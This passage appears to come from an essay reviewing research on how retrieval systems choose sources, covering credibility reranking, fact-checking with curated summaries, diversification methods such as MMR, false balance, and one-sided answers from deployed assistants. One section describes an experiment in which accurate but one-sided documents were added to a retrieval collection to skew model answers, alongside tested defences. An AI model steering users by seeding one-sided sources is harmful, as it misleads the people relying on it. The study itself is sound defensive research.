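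Such rules might tell an agent to be wary of news aggregators, or to report a prediction as a prediction. They can also make up for popularity rankings, which undervalue small specialist sites.

Anthropic's account is useful because it comes from people who watched a real system fail, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The 90.2% improvement the company reports on an internal test comes from comparing several agents with a single agent, not prompts with and without the source rules. Anthropic's automated judge scores source quality as well as factual accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. An overall score from that judge could therefore rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

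A more direct method is to build credibility into the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source:

score(*q*, *d*) = similarity(*q*, *d*) × *λ*(*s*)

Suppose a forum post on fasting has a similarity of 0.9 and a health agency's page has 0.7. If forums have a reliability of 0.6 and agencies have 1.0, multiplying similarity by reliability gives the post a score of 0.54 and the agency's page 0.70, so the agency's page moves ahead.

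On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of the top five results that counted as relevant from 48% to 72%. The collection was tiny, and its labels let the system identify the less credible sources. On the web, a system would have to work out how reliable each source is. The test also measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a model would have given better answers.

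Errors in credibility scores can make answers less accurate. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports a test of CAG-7B, a small model fine-tuned to take account of credibility scores, on HotpotQA questions with one low-credibility document added to each. On a measure that gives partial credit for matching words, the model got 21.5 out of 100 with ideal credibility scores and 17.9 with scores estimated by an automated evaluator. Self-RAG-7B, which doesn't use credibility scores, got 28.0, more than CAG-7B got even with ideal scores. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that credibility scores are harmful.

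Training can also improve how a model uses the sources it already has. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward that depends on whether an answer accounts for which sources are independent and handles conflicts between them properly. The researchers trained a model with this reward, and the average rating of its answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Better sources can't explain the gain, because the retrieved documents were kept the same. But the rating only measures how well an answer handles its evidence, so the gain doesn't show that the answers became more truthful.

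### When someone has already checked the claim

The largest improvement in accuracy comes from an experiment on political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information.

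The researchers also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles. In some tests, software found the summaries most similar to the claim and added them to the prompt. The table shows how often four of the models chose PolitiFact's label, either without summaries or with six.

| Model | Memory alone | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
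| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | Not tested | 41% | Not tested |

The study's main measure is macro F1, which gives each of the six labels equal weight. For each label, it combines precision (how often the model was right when it used the label) with recall (how many of the claims with that label it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

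GPT-4o's macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the six labels, was 0.26 from memory, 0.76 with web search, 0.90 with summaries and 0.92 with both. Across all models and settings, summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%.

Web search barely helped the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. Adding web search to the summaries slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but OpenAI's search versions are separate models, so search may not be the only cause.

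The summaries worked so well mainly because they contained the answer. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the matching article was among the six in 98% of cases. A model only had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict. Because the test used PolitiFact's verdicts as the correct answers, copying a mistaken verdict would also count as correct.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their results support the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, because the models could copy the verdicts they were given, which takes very little reasoning. Even then, access wasn't always enough, as Llama 3.2 3B still got most of the labels wrong. Giving the models only the evidence, without the verdicts, would have tested their reasoning much better.

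Web search probably improved answers partly for the same reason. Without summaries, GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. In those cases, it too may have found a finished fact-check instead of working out the answer from other evidence.

The results also suggest that a source's general credibility matters less than whether it addresses the exact claim. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that nearly 99% of the sources cited by search-enabled models were rated "Generally Credible" by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, though its ratings cover only some of the cited sites. Still, GPT-4o with web search got nearly a quarter of the labels wrong, and replacing the few unreliable sites could hardly have fixed those errors.

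GPT-4o could recognise that a claim was false and still be marked wrong, because PolitiFact has a separate label, "Pants on Fire", for false claims that are also ridiculous. Even with both search and summaries, the model correctly labelled only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, and it seems to have labelled most of the others "False".

How much a curated database helps depends on how many of the claims users ask about are in it. Suppose GPT-4o is right about 86% of the claims in the database, as in this test, and 27% of the others, as it was when answering from memory. If the database covers half of the claims, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would be about 57%, compared with the 77% it achieved with web search. The database would have to cover about 85% of claims to match web search, though the real figure would depend on how often the web also has a finished fact-check.

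Coverage is hardest for breaking news, because professional fact-checkers need time to investigate. When coverage is missing, an assistant should say that it lacks the evidence to judge. The models in this study were poor at recognising when the matching summary was missing, but it was missing so rarely that the test provides limited evidence.

Other subjects have equivalents of a finished check. For fasting and diabetes, the closest is a recent systematic review, in which researchers have already found the relevant trials and assessed their quality. An agent that finds one can rely on that work instead of judging each trial from a snippet. But a review rarely gives a single label to copy, and the agent still has to check that the review covers the right patients and is up to date, and that the answer keeps the review's qualifications. Without such a review, the agent has to assess the studies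 itself, and models that give impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones are not yet reliable at that.

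## Do more varied sources improve accuracy when there is a known answer?

An agent that finds no fact-check or systematic review has to combine sources that may each be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five sources gives the right one 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. This is the basic argument for reading more than one source, but the benefit shrinks quickly when sources copy each other or are less accurate.

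| Five sources | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, all independent | 84% |
| Each right 70% of the time, two of them copies | 78% |
| Each right 70% of the time, three of them copies | 70% |
| Each right 60% of the time, all independent | 68% |
| Each right 40% of the time, all independent | 32% |

The three copies always give the same answer, so they decide every majority vote, and the five sources together are no more accurate than one. An agent that recognised the copies and counted them as one source would have three independent votes and be right 78% of the time. Copy detection, which Dong and her co-authors tried on online bookshops, is a way to do this.

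Adding weaker sources can also lower accuracy. If five independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right less often than one source that is right 70% of the time. Each of the five would have to be right about 61% of the time to match that source, and about 75% of the time to match one that is right 90% of the time. On a question that most sources get wrong, the majority answer is less reliable than any one source.

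These figures apply to questions with only two possible answers. When there are many possible wrong answers, as with a date, sources that make independent mistakes tend to give different answers, while sources that copy a mistake still give the same one. If the mistakes are independent, the right answer can therefore win with less than half the votes.

For numerical estimates, such as a town's population, a simple formula gives the number of independent sources that *n* correlated ones are worth:

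effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as sources are added if their errors tend to go in the same direction. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 sources with unrelated errors, and adding more can never raise that above 2.

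The formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, but real sources come in clusters. If three of five sources are copies of each other and the other two are independent, the average correlation is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3 effective sources. But a majority vote among the five is only as accurate as one source, because the three copies always form the majority. The formula is a rough guide to how much correlation reduces the benefit of extra sources, and it shouldn't be used to predict an agent's accuracy.

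### The gains from Vendi-RAG and DF-RAG

Most experiments on diversification in RAG test whether variety helps by completing the evidence, rather than by cancelling out errors as it does in the majority vote. *Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) gives the example "Which city is the capital of the African country where Mount Kilimanjaro is located?" An agent needs one passage that places the mountain in Tanzania and another that names Dodoma as the capital. Five accurate passages about the mountain could all leave out the capital.

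Vendi-RAG first retrieves documents using a weighted sum of their Vendi score, which measures diversity, and their similarity to the question. Diversity starts with a weight of 0.8. A language model uses the documents to reason through an answer, and another model grades it. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the query, changes the weight based on the grade and tries again. A grade of 3 out of 10 sets the weight on diversity to 0.7, and a grade of 9 sets it to 0.1. One passage in the paper wrongly describes the reverse, with better answers leading to more diversity.

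Rezaei and Dieng compared the system with Adaptive-RAG, which also searches in several steps but has no diversity objective. The table shows the gains with GPT-3.5 in percentage points. F1 here gives partial credit for matching words.

| Test set | Accuracy gain in the abstract | Accuracy gain in the results | Exact-match gain | F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
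| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| MuSiQue | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

The Vendi-RAG paper's abstract doesn't match its detailed results, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from diversity, because Vendi-RAG also grades its own answers and rewrites its queries, which could help even if it always retrieved the most similar documents. As Brouillette and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't test the choice of documents separately from the extra model calls.

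*DF-RAG* (Khan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of diversity for each question. One language model breaks the question into steps. A variant of maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which penalises documents for resembling those already on the list, then produces ten candidate sets of five passages, each with a different balance of relevance and diversity. A second model rates how well each set supports each step, from 0 to 5, and the system writes its answer from the set with the highest total.

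The researchers tested two models on five sets of questions with three passage lengths, for 30 comparisons with ordinary retrieval. DF-RAG raised F1 by an average of 2.8 points but lowered it in three comparisons. Using one fixed level of diversity for each test set raised F1 by an average of 1.6 points. That figure is generous because the researchers picked whichever level scored best on the test set, and the options included no diversification, so this method couldn't do worse than ordinary retrieval.

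The paper's headline figure is a gain of 4–10%. The largest gain, 9.5 points, came from a version that also gave the answering model the plan and a short draft answer. Without those additions, the gain in the same comparison was 2.6 points.

Khan and colleagues also estimated the gain from choosing the ideal level of diversity for each question, using the correct answers to pick the best of eleven levels. This raised F1 by roughly 7 to 19 points. Some of that gain is luck, because the best of eleven attempts would usually beat a single attempt even if diversity made no difference.

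### Studies in which MMR did nothing or did harm

Brouillette and colleagues cite two evaluations that found no advantage for MMR. In *ARAGOG* (2024), MMR did not significantly improve on ordinary similarity search. In a 2026 biomedical study, Bal and Puhan kept the answering model and the embeddings the same and concluded that MMR "sacrifices answer relevancy for diversity".

Liu, Gu and colleagues tested MMR in *Lost at the End* (2026) on questions about images, such as who operates a railway station in a photograph. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B five or ten passages out of 50 candidates and tried three MMR weights. The best of the six settings raised accuracy by 1.0 point, but the margin of error for the change included zero in all six.

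This may be because the model relies most on the first passage. With ten passages, it answered 45.2% of questions correctly when the passage with the answer came first, and 28.6% when it came last. MMR always puts the most relevant passage first, so it only changes the passages that this model uses least. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had a gap of only 10.5 points, so newer assistants may be less affected.

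Liu and colleagues also tested whether a second passage with the answer helps. On 240 questions, when the first passage already contained the answer, adding a second one in last place raised accuracy from 50.8% to 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model gained little from the kind of agreement that makes a majority vote work. But the two passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, so a careful reader wouldn't have treated them as independent confirmation either.

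Models can also fail to use varied sources when a question has many acceptable answers. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that retrieving more varied documents did not necessarily make answers more varied.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested MMR as one of many components in complete RAG systems. Across 167 configurations, MMR lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 3.6%. Turning it off was one of the three changes that most improved retrieval in their starting system. The three gains should have added up to 47%, but a system with all three changes improved by only 17%. This may be because a good reranker already removes some of the poor passages that MMR lets in.

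This is evidence about retrieval, not about whether answers are correct. In the same experiments, retrieval quality had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how well the retrieved documents supported the answers. Levy and colleagues also tested retrieval on only 93 queries, so MMR's average effect could easily differ on another collection.

### What happens when the pool contains copies

Brouillette and colleagues argue that these studies disagree because their candidate pools contain different amounts of repetition. They tested this on HotpotQA, where each question needs two Wikipedia articles. They added copies to pools of about 100 passages while keeping the number of candidates the same. Each copy had the original's sentences in a different order. Half were copies of passages that the question needed, and the rest were copies of passages picked at random from the pool. A copy of an article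 already on the list earned no extra credit.

The table shows the average share of the needed articles in the pool that reached the top five. The MMR weight is 0.7. Two passages count as near-duplicates if their embedding similarity is above 0.95.

| Copies added, relative to the pool | Near-duplicate pairs | Most similar passages | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 76.7% | 73.0% |
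| 10% | 0.30% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.3% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

MMR helps a lot when the pool of passages is repetitive, because without it, copies of one needed article push the other out of the top five. It does harm when the pool has few or no near-duplicates. The point at which MMR starts to do better than ranking without it lies between 0.12% and 0.30% of pairs being near-duplicates, which is only about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages.

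It is hard to know which side of the crossover a web search falls on. If 17 of 100 search results duplicated others, about the same share as in the government web pages mentioned earlier, there would be at least 17 duplicate pairs, just past the crossover. But a search provider may remove many duplicates before the agent sees them, and the crossover varies with the questions and the embedding model.

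Copying the exact passages a question needs is also a harsh test, as the researchers acknowledge. They tried a more natural one by cutting passages into overlapping chunks of 60 words, as many RAG systems do. With the heaviest overlap, similarity search found 75.0% of the needed articles and MMR found 76.6%. With no overlap, similarity search found 78.1% and MMR found 77.6%. The effect is in the same direction as in the copying test, but much smaller.

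Repetition matters less when one passage is enough. On SciFact, where 92% of queries have a single relevant document, MMR made no significant difference however many copies the researchers added. Copies further down the list don't matter if that document is at the top. On MuSiQue, a milder form of diversification helped by 1.1 points on questions that need two passages and by 4.8 points on those that need four.

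This account fits most of the earlier results. Each image question depended on one passage, so MMR had little to add. Vendi-RAG searches repeatedly for pieces of the same question and may retrieve overlapping text each time. DF-RAG takes its passages from long documents cut into chunks, which Brouillette and colleagues say inherently produces a repetitive pool. But they didn't rerun either system, and their test on chunks without overlap suggests that chunking alone doesn't always make MMR worthwhile. The extra model calls in both systems would explain part of the gains equally well.

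### Diversifying only when the results repeat

A developer can't usually know in advance how repetitive a pool will be, so Brouillette and colleagues propose a rule that checks each search. The system first selects the five passages most similar to the question and calculates their Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct documents they amount to. If the score is lower than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs, the system uses MMR; otherwise, it keeps the original five.

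Suppose a question needs two pieces of evidence. If every pair among the five passages has a similarity of 0.95, the Vendi score is 1.25, which is below 2, so the system diversifies the list. If every pair has a similarity of 0.6, the score is 2.9, and the system doesn't change the list. A question that needs only one piece never triggers the rule, because the score can't fall below 1.

On HotpotQA, the rule diversified on 0.7% of questions in clean pools and on 81% when added copies made up 10% of the pool. Averaged over eight levels of copying, it found 74.8% of the needed articles, compared with 73.3% for always using MMR and 65.7% for never using it. The small advantage over always using MMR depends on the mix of levels, and diversification did better at five of the eight. The advantage would be larger, up to 6 points, in a system whose pools are mostly clean.

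The rule also worked fairly well on 15 further tests. It lowered scores by at most 2 points when there was little or no added repetition, and raised them by up to 24 points at the highest level of added repetition. It takes about 20 microseconds per query, while DF-RAG needs a language model to judge every candidate set.

The researchers then checked whether better retrieval led to better answers. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B's answer exactly matched the correct one.

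| Test set | Copies added | Most similar passages | Always MMR | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 50.8% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 41.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | None | 63.4% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 100% | 49.5% | 55.5% | 55.4% |

These results come from single runs, but the pattern is the same on both test sets. It also appeared with an older and much smaller model, for which the researchers calculated margins of error. On HotpotQA with the most copies, MMR led by 22 points in finding the needed articles but by only 6 points in correct answers, possibly because the model already knew some of the answers or worked them out from one article.

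Diversification also didn't fully undo the damage from the copies. With MMR, 47.8% of answers were correct in the most repetitive HotpotQA pools, compared with 50.8% for ordinary search in clean ones. Removing copies before the search would be better where possible, and it takes very little work for exact copies.

The rule has a practical weakness because it depends on knowing how many pieces of evidence a question requires. The researchers took this number from the test sets' labels. An agent would have to estimate it, perhaps by breaking the question into steps, and the researchers didn't test how well the rule works with estimates.

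### What the 1925 Birthday Honours search was missing

Detecting repetition doesn't identify what the system should retrieve instead. In the Birthday Honours search described earlier, the question needed both the 1925 list and the article on George V, but neither similarity search nor MMR found the article. Similarity search filled four places with lists from other years. Each list names different people, so they weren't copies, and several would be useful to someone comparing honours across the 1920s, but they didn't add the missing evidence for this question.

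Brouillette and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which they call the RNG-Score. It penalises a document only if another document is closer to the question and also closer to that document than the question is. In the version used for this example, the score of document *w* for question *q* is:

score = *d*(*q*, *w*) + Σ max(0, *d*(*q*, *w*) − *d*(*v*, *w*))

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings, the sum covers every document *v* closer to the question than *w*, and lower scores are better. For example, say the 1925 list is 0.25 from the question, the 1924 list 0.30 and the George V document 0.45. If the two lists are 0.05 apart, the 1924 list gets a penalty of 0.25 and a score of 0.55. If the George V document is 0.60 from both lists, it gets no penalty, so its score stays at 0.45 and it ranks ahead of the 1924 list.

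In the real search, this method put George V fifth, after the 1925 list, David Lloyd George, the 1915 list and the Holy Roman Emperor Henry V. The results therefore included both pieces of evidence, though two of the others were clearly irrelevant. Across HotpotQA, the method did about as well as similarity search in clean pools. With the most copies, it found 65% of the needed articles, about 10 percentage points less than MMR.

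A reranker made a bigger difference than any of these methods did in clean pools. With embeddings alone, the top five results contained 74.8% of the articles that HotpotQA questions needed. Reranking with a cross-encoder raised this to 89.6%, and applying MMR afterwards lowered it to 84.6%.

An agent can also read the 1925 list, notice that it still needs to know about the king, and search for him by name. The experiments on fixed pools don't measure this, because they only show what to do with one set of results. An agent that writes good follow-up queries may have less need to diversify each set.

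### Different wording and independent publishers

None of these experiments varies whether the passages come from independent publishers, and the majority arithmetic depends on that independence. The repeated passages were shuffled copies or overlapping chunks of the same text. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue also reward a system for finding the passages that contain the answer, and don't require it to decide which of several conflicting sources is right. The results are therefore good evidence about the effect of missing information, but provide very little evidence about whether varied sources cancel out each other's errors.

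Methods based on embeddings could reduce the number of independent sources. Suppose three archives have separately checked the Titanic's records and each report, in similar words, that it sailed on April 10, while a fan site gives April 14. MMR may keep only one of the archives because the others look redundant. The agent would see one source for each date instead of three for April 10 and one for April 14. MMR might also keep several reworded copies of a single press release because they look different enough.

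The closest evidence on independence comes from work on other problems. In the bookshop experiment, discounting copies made a simple vote considerably more accurate. This strongly supports the arithmetic, but the researchers changed how a formula counted the sources, not which sources a language model read.

A model also probably wouldn't make good use of independent sources if it had them. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were swayed almost as much by one social media user repeating a claim as by two users who agreed, so they would gain little from independent confirmation.

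Testing this with real publishers would require knowing how each source learned a fact, which can't be reliably determined from a page's embedding or web address. Choosing sites with different owners wouldn't be enough, because separately owned newspapers can repeat the same mistaken agency report. Sources with the same owner can also be independent, since two reporters at one newspaper might each check a fact themselves.

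## Do more varied sources help on contested questions?

Contested questions have no known answer to check an agent's answer against, so researchers have to decide what a good answer would look like before they can test whether varied sources help. An answer could give each side equal space, or space in proportion to either the evidence for it or the number of experts who agree with it.

These standards can lead to very different answers. Suppose 17 of 20 equally good studies find that a treatment works, three find that it doesn't, and 95% of specialists recommend it. The case against the treatment would fill half the answer if both sides got equal space, 15% if space followed the evidence, and 5% if it followed expert opinion.

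### The case for each standard

Equal space makes the most sense when a question depends on values. If the question is whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, for example, dividing the space by number of supporters would just reward the more popular view. Equal space also requires the least judgment from the agent, which leaves less room for the agent's own biases. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites a description of balance in science journalism as a substitute for checking claims, which reporters often lack the time or expertise to do. An agent that reads a few snippets is similarly ill-equipped to check claims.

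But someone still has to decide what the sides are. If people who support a policy for economic reasons and people who support it for moral reasons count as two sides, and opponents count as one, then giving each side equal space gives supporters two-thirds of it.

Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence suits factual questions, because the user wants to know which way the evidence leans and how strongly. But evidence is hard to measure. Counting documents gives a trial with 12 patients the same weight as one with 10,000, and so does averaging across a candidate pool if every document counts equally.

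The share of studies that support a claim is not the probability that it is true, even when the studies are equally good. Suppose the claim was as likely as not to be true before the studies, and each study independently reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. If seventeen studies support the claim and three oppose it, the odds that it is true are (0.7/0.3)¹⁴, or about 140,000 to 1. Real studies share methods and mistakes, so the true odds would be much lower. Still, an answer that devotes 15% of its words to the three dissenting studies could make the question seem more open than it is, unless it also states plainly how strong the evidence is.

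Expert opinion is a sensible guide on technical subjects because it can include knowledge that an agent would struggle to get from documents, such as which trials were badly run. However, experts can share a mistake, and it may be hard to find out what they think. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to look for agreement in the literature on high-temperature superconductors. The apparent consensus differed between families of materials, changed over time, and shifted when the researchers took citations and methods into account. The researchers also struggled to agree fully among themselves.

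### False balance in climate reporting

Giving opposing views equal space creates false balance when the evidence strongly favours one of them. Boykoff and Boykoff looked for false balance in a random sample of 636 articles on global warming, published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*.

The researchers classified 340 articles on the causes of warming. They found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural changes could explain all of the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised human causes, an approach the researchers considered closest to the scientific position. They based their account of that position mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, so they were in effect using the expert-opinion standard.

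Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 emphasised human causes. The even split became common from 1990, as the subject grew more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent. An agent that searched only these newspapers could therefore conclude that scientists were evenly divided, even if it sampled the coverage perfectly.

The researchers also classified 367 articles on responses to warming and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to different options, from voluntary and cautious measures to mandatory and urgent ones. They count this as bias too, because they say scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people should do.

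That objection is right. Climate scientists can estimate the damage from continued emissions, but choosing between a voluntary scheme and a mandatory one also depends on how people value costs, freedom and the interests of future generations. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who defends giving opposing views equal weight on political and social questions but rejects it on scientific ones. Their figure for causes is good evidence of false balance, and much stronger evidence than their figure for responses.

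### Changing answers with accurate documents

Choosing sources carries two opposite risks, false balance and one-sided selection. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a one-sided set of accurate documents can shift an answer. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether it is wise to sell birth control without a prescription. Their collection included arguments for and against from ProCon, a website about public debates, and neutral passages from Wikipedia.

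The researchers then added two to seven short documents per topic, all arguing the same side. A language model wrote these documents from ProCon's material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five highest-ranked documents. GPT-5 mini then labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. The average was +0.04 before they added any documents, and the table shows how it changed. The shares are averages across topics and count only the for-and-against documents.

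| Added documents as a share of the topic's arguments | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the highest level, the added documents took up an average of 1.7 of the five places when they were supporting and 1.4 when they were opposing. They made up less than a fifth of the arguments in the collection but about a third of what the model read.

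Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, shifted in the same directions. Their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 with supporting documents and from −0.10 to −0.42 with opposing ones. The instructions probably made the shifts larger by requiring the models to use only the documents, answer directly and not say that the documents were insufficient. An assistant that can search again or point out that its sources all agree might shift less.

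### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues' remedy is a fixed quota. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents by its stance on the question: supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If it can't fill a category, it searches down to rank 50, and then fills any remaining places by rank.

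In another test, the researchers warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly. The table compares these remedies with random choice and MMR at the highest level of added documents.

| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
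| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five chosen at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five chosen by MMR from the top 20 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota had a much larger effect than the instruction. An instruction can make a model more cautious about one-sided documents, but it can't supply the arguments those documents leave out.

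MMR selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, but its answers leaned further towards the opposing side when the researchers had added opposing documents. This is probably because documents can differ in wording and argument while taking the same side. With supporting documents, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough to be due to chance. MMR therefore gives some protection against many one-sided documents, even though it ignores stance.

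The quota depends on the classifier, which can mistake what a document is criticising. On a question about electronic voting machines, two of the added documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing the machines, so the model received four documents supporting the machines and none opposing them. The quota gave the model one more of the added documents than it would have received otherwise. At least one of the five chosen documents was mislabelled on 30% of questions when the researchers added supporting documents, and on 23% when they added opposing ones.

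### When a score of zero is the wrong target

Yang and colleagues count an average score near 0 as success, but the average can be near 0 even if every answer is one-sided. It would be 0, for example, if 105 answers supported their side and 105 opposed it.

The bigger problem is that the score doesn't depend on what the evidence supports. Suppose again that 17 of 20 equally good studies support a claim. If each supporting study counts as +1 and each opposing study as −1, the average is (17 − 3)/20, or 0.7. Under the quota, the sources would be two studies from each side and a neutral background page, which average 0.

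| Five documents chosen | Average | Distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | 0 | 0.7 |
| Five supporting | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Four supporting, one opposing | 0.6 | 0.1 |

By this measure, the quota misrepresents the evidence more than a completely one-sided selection would. But a reader of the one-sided selection would never learn that any studies disagreed. Choosing five of the 20 studies at random would also leave out all three dissenting ones about 40% of the time. That is a good reason to reserve one place for the minority, but not to give it as many places as the majority.

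Yang and colleagues also checked whether the quota and the instruction made answers worse when nobody had added one-sided documents. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, and two human raters also saw an improvement on a smaller sample. The accuracy rating barely changed, at about 4.8, but GPT-5.4 judged accuracy only against the documents supplied. The experiment is good evidence that the remedies make answers more complete, but not that they make them more truthful.

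A target of 0 is reasonable for many of these questions because they concern public policy and depend partly on values. It would be a bad target for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism. If none of the top 20 results claimed that vaccines cause autism, the system would search down to rank 50 for two that did.

### Finding the other side

To meet any standard that gives the minority side some space, an agent must first find that side. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) tested this with BERDS, a set of about 3,200 questions such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" The questions come from a debate website, US opinion surveys and a collection of opposing arguments. They have an average of 2.3 perspectives each, and a search succeeds only if its top five passages include all of a question's perspectives.

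The best combination, the embedding retriever NV-Embed-v2 searching 906 million web passages, succeeded on 39.5% of questions. The same retriever succeeded on 35.4% when it searched pages found through Google and on 17.9% when it searched Wikipedia. These rates are approximate because a smaller model judged which passages expressed which view, and it disagreed with human labels about 12% of the time.

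The missing views were usually available. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several other retrievers, the pool contained every view for 89% of questions in the large web collection and 81% in the Google pages. The main problem was therefore getting the different views into the top five.

When a search found only one of two sides, that side more often agreed with the question. Searching for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" also returned more passages that agreed with that statement than searching for its opposite did.

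Agents can search for each view separately. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several possible views on each question, then took the top results for each view in turn. Separate searches raised the success rate from 30.6% to 33.7% with the retriever Contriever on the large web collection, and MMR raised it to 33.6%. Separate searches helped in six of eight combinations of retriever and collection, and MMR helped in four. Either method is worth trying, but neither solves most of the problem.

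BERDS gives full credit for one passage per view, so an even split scores no higher than four passages against one. But its scoring treats every listed view as worth including. GPT-4 wrote many of the opposing views by reversing a statement from the debate website. A benchmark built this way for settled scientific questions would reward retrievers for finding fringe claims.

### One-sided answers from deployed assistants

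Deployed assistants often present only one side of a debate. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several products with 168 debate questions based on ProCon topics. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side.

| System | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% |
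| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, and GPT-5's deep research did so for more than half. These rates are surprisingly high, since an answer needed only one opposing statement to avoid being counted as one-sided, and GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements across all the questions in the study.

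The wording of the questions explains some of this. For example, a user who asks "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" is requesting reasons for one side, and an answer that lists them is following the request. A good answer would still mention that many people reject the premise.

A one-sided answer can also be correct when the evidence strongly favours that side. But the evidence can't strongly favour both sides, so this doesn't justify an assistant changing sides with the wording of the question. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example of GPT-5 deep research doing so, with a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of the same debate.

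All these products have changed since August 2025, so the rates are better evidence of a common failure than of how today's assistants compare.

### Asking for balance

Developers could ask a model to acknowledge disagreement. *ConflictScore* tested this with a measure that splits an answer into claims and checks each claim against every source. The score is the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict, so lower is better. A sentence that mentions both sides can go uncounted, because a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

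The researchers gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question's main subject. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another included instructions to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third added detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
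|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
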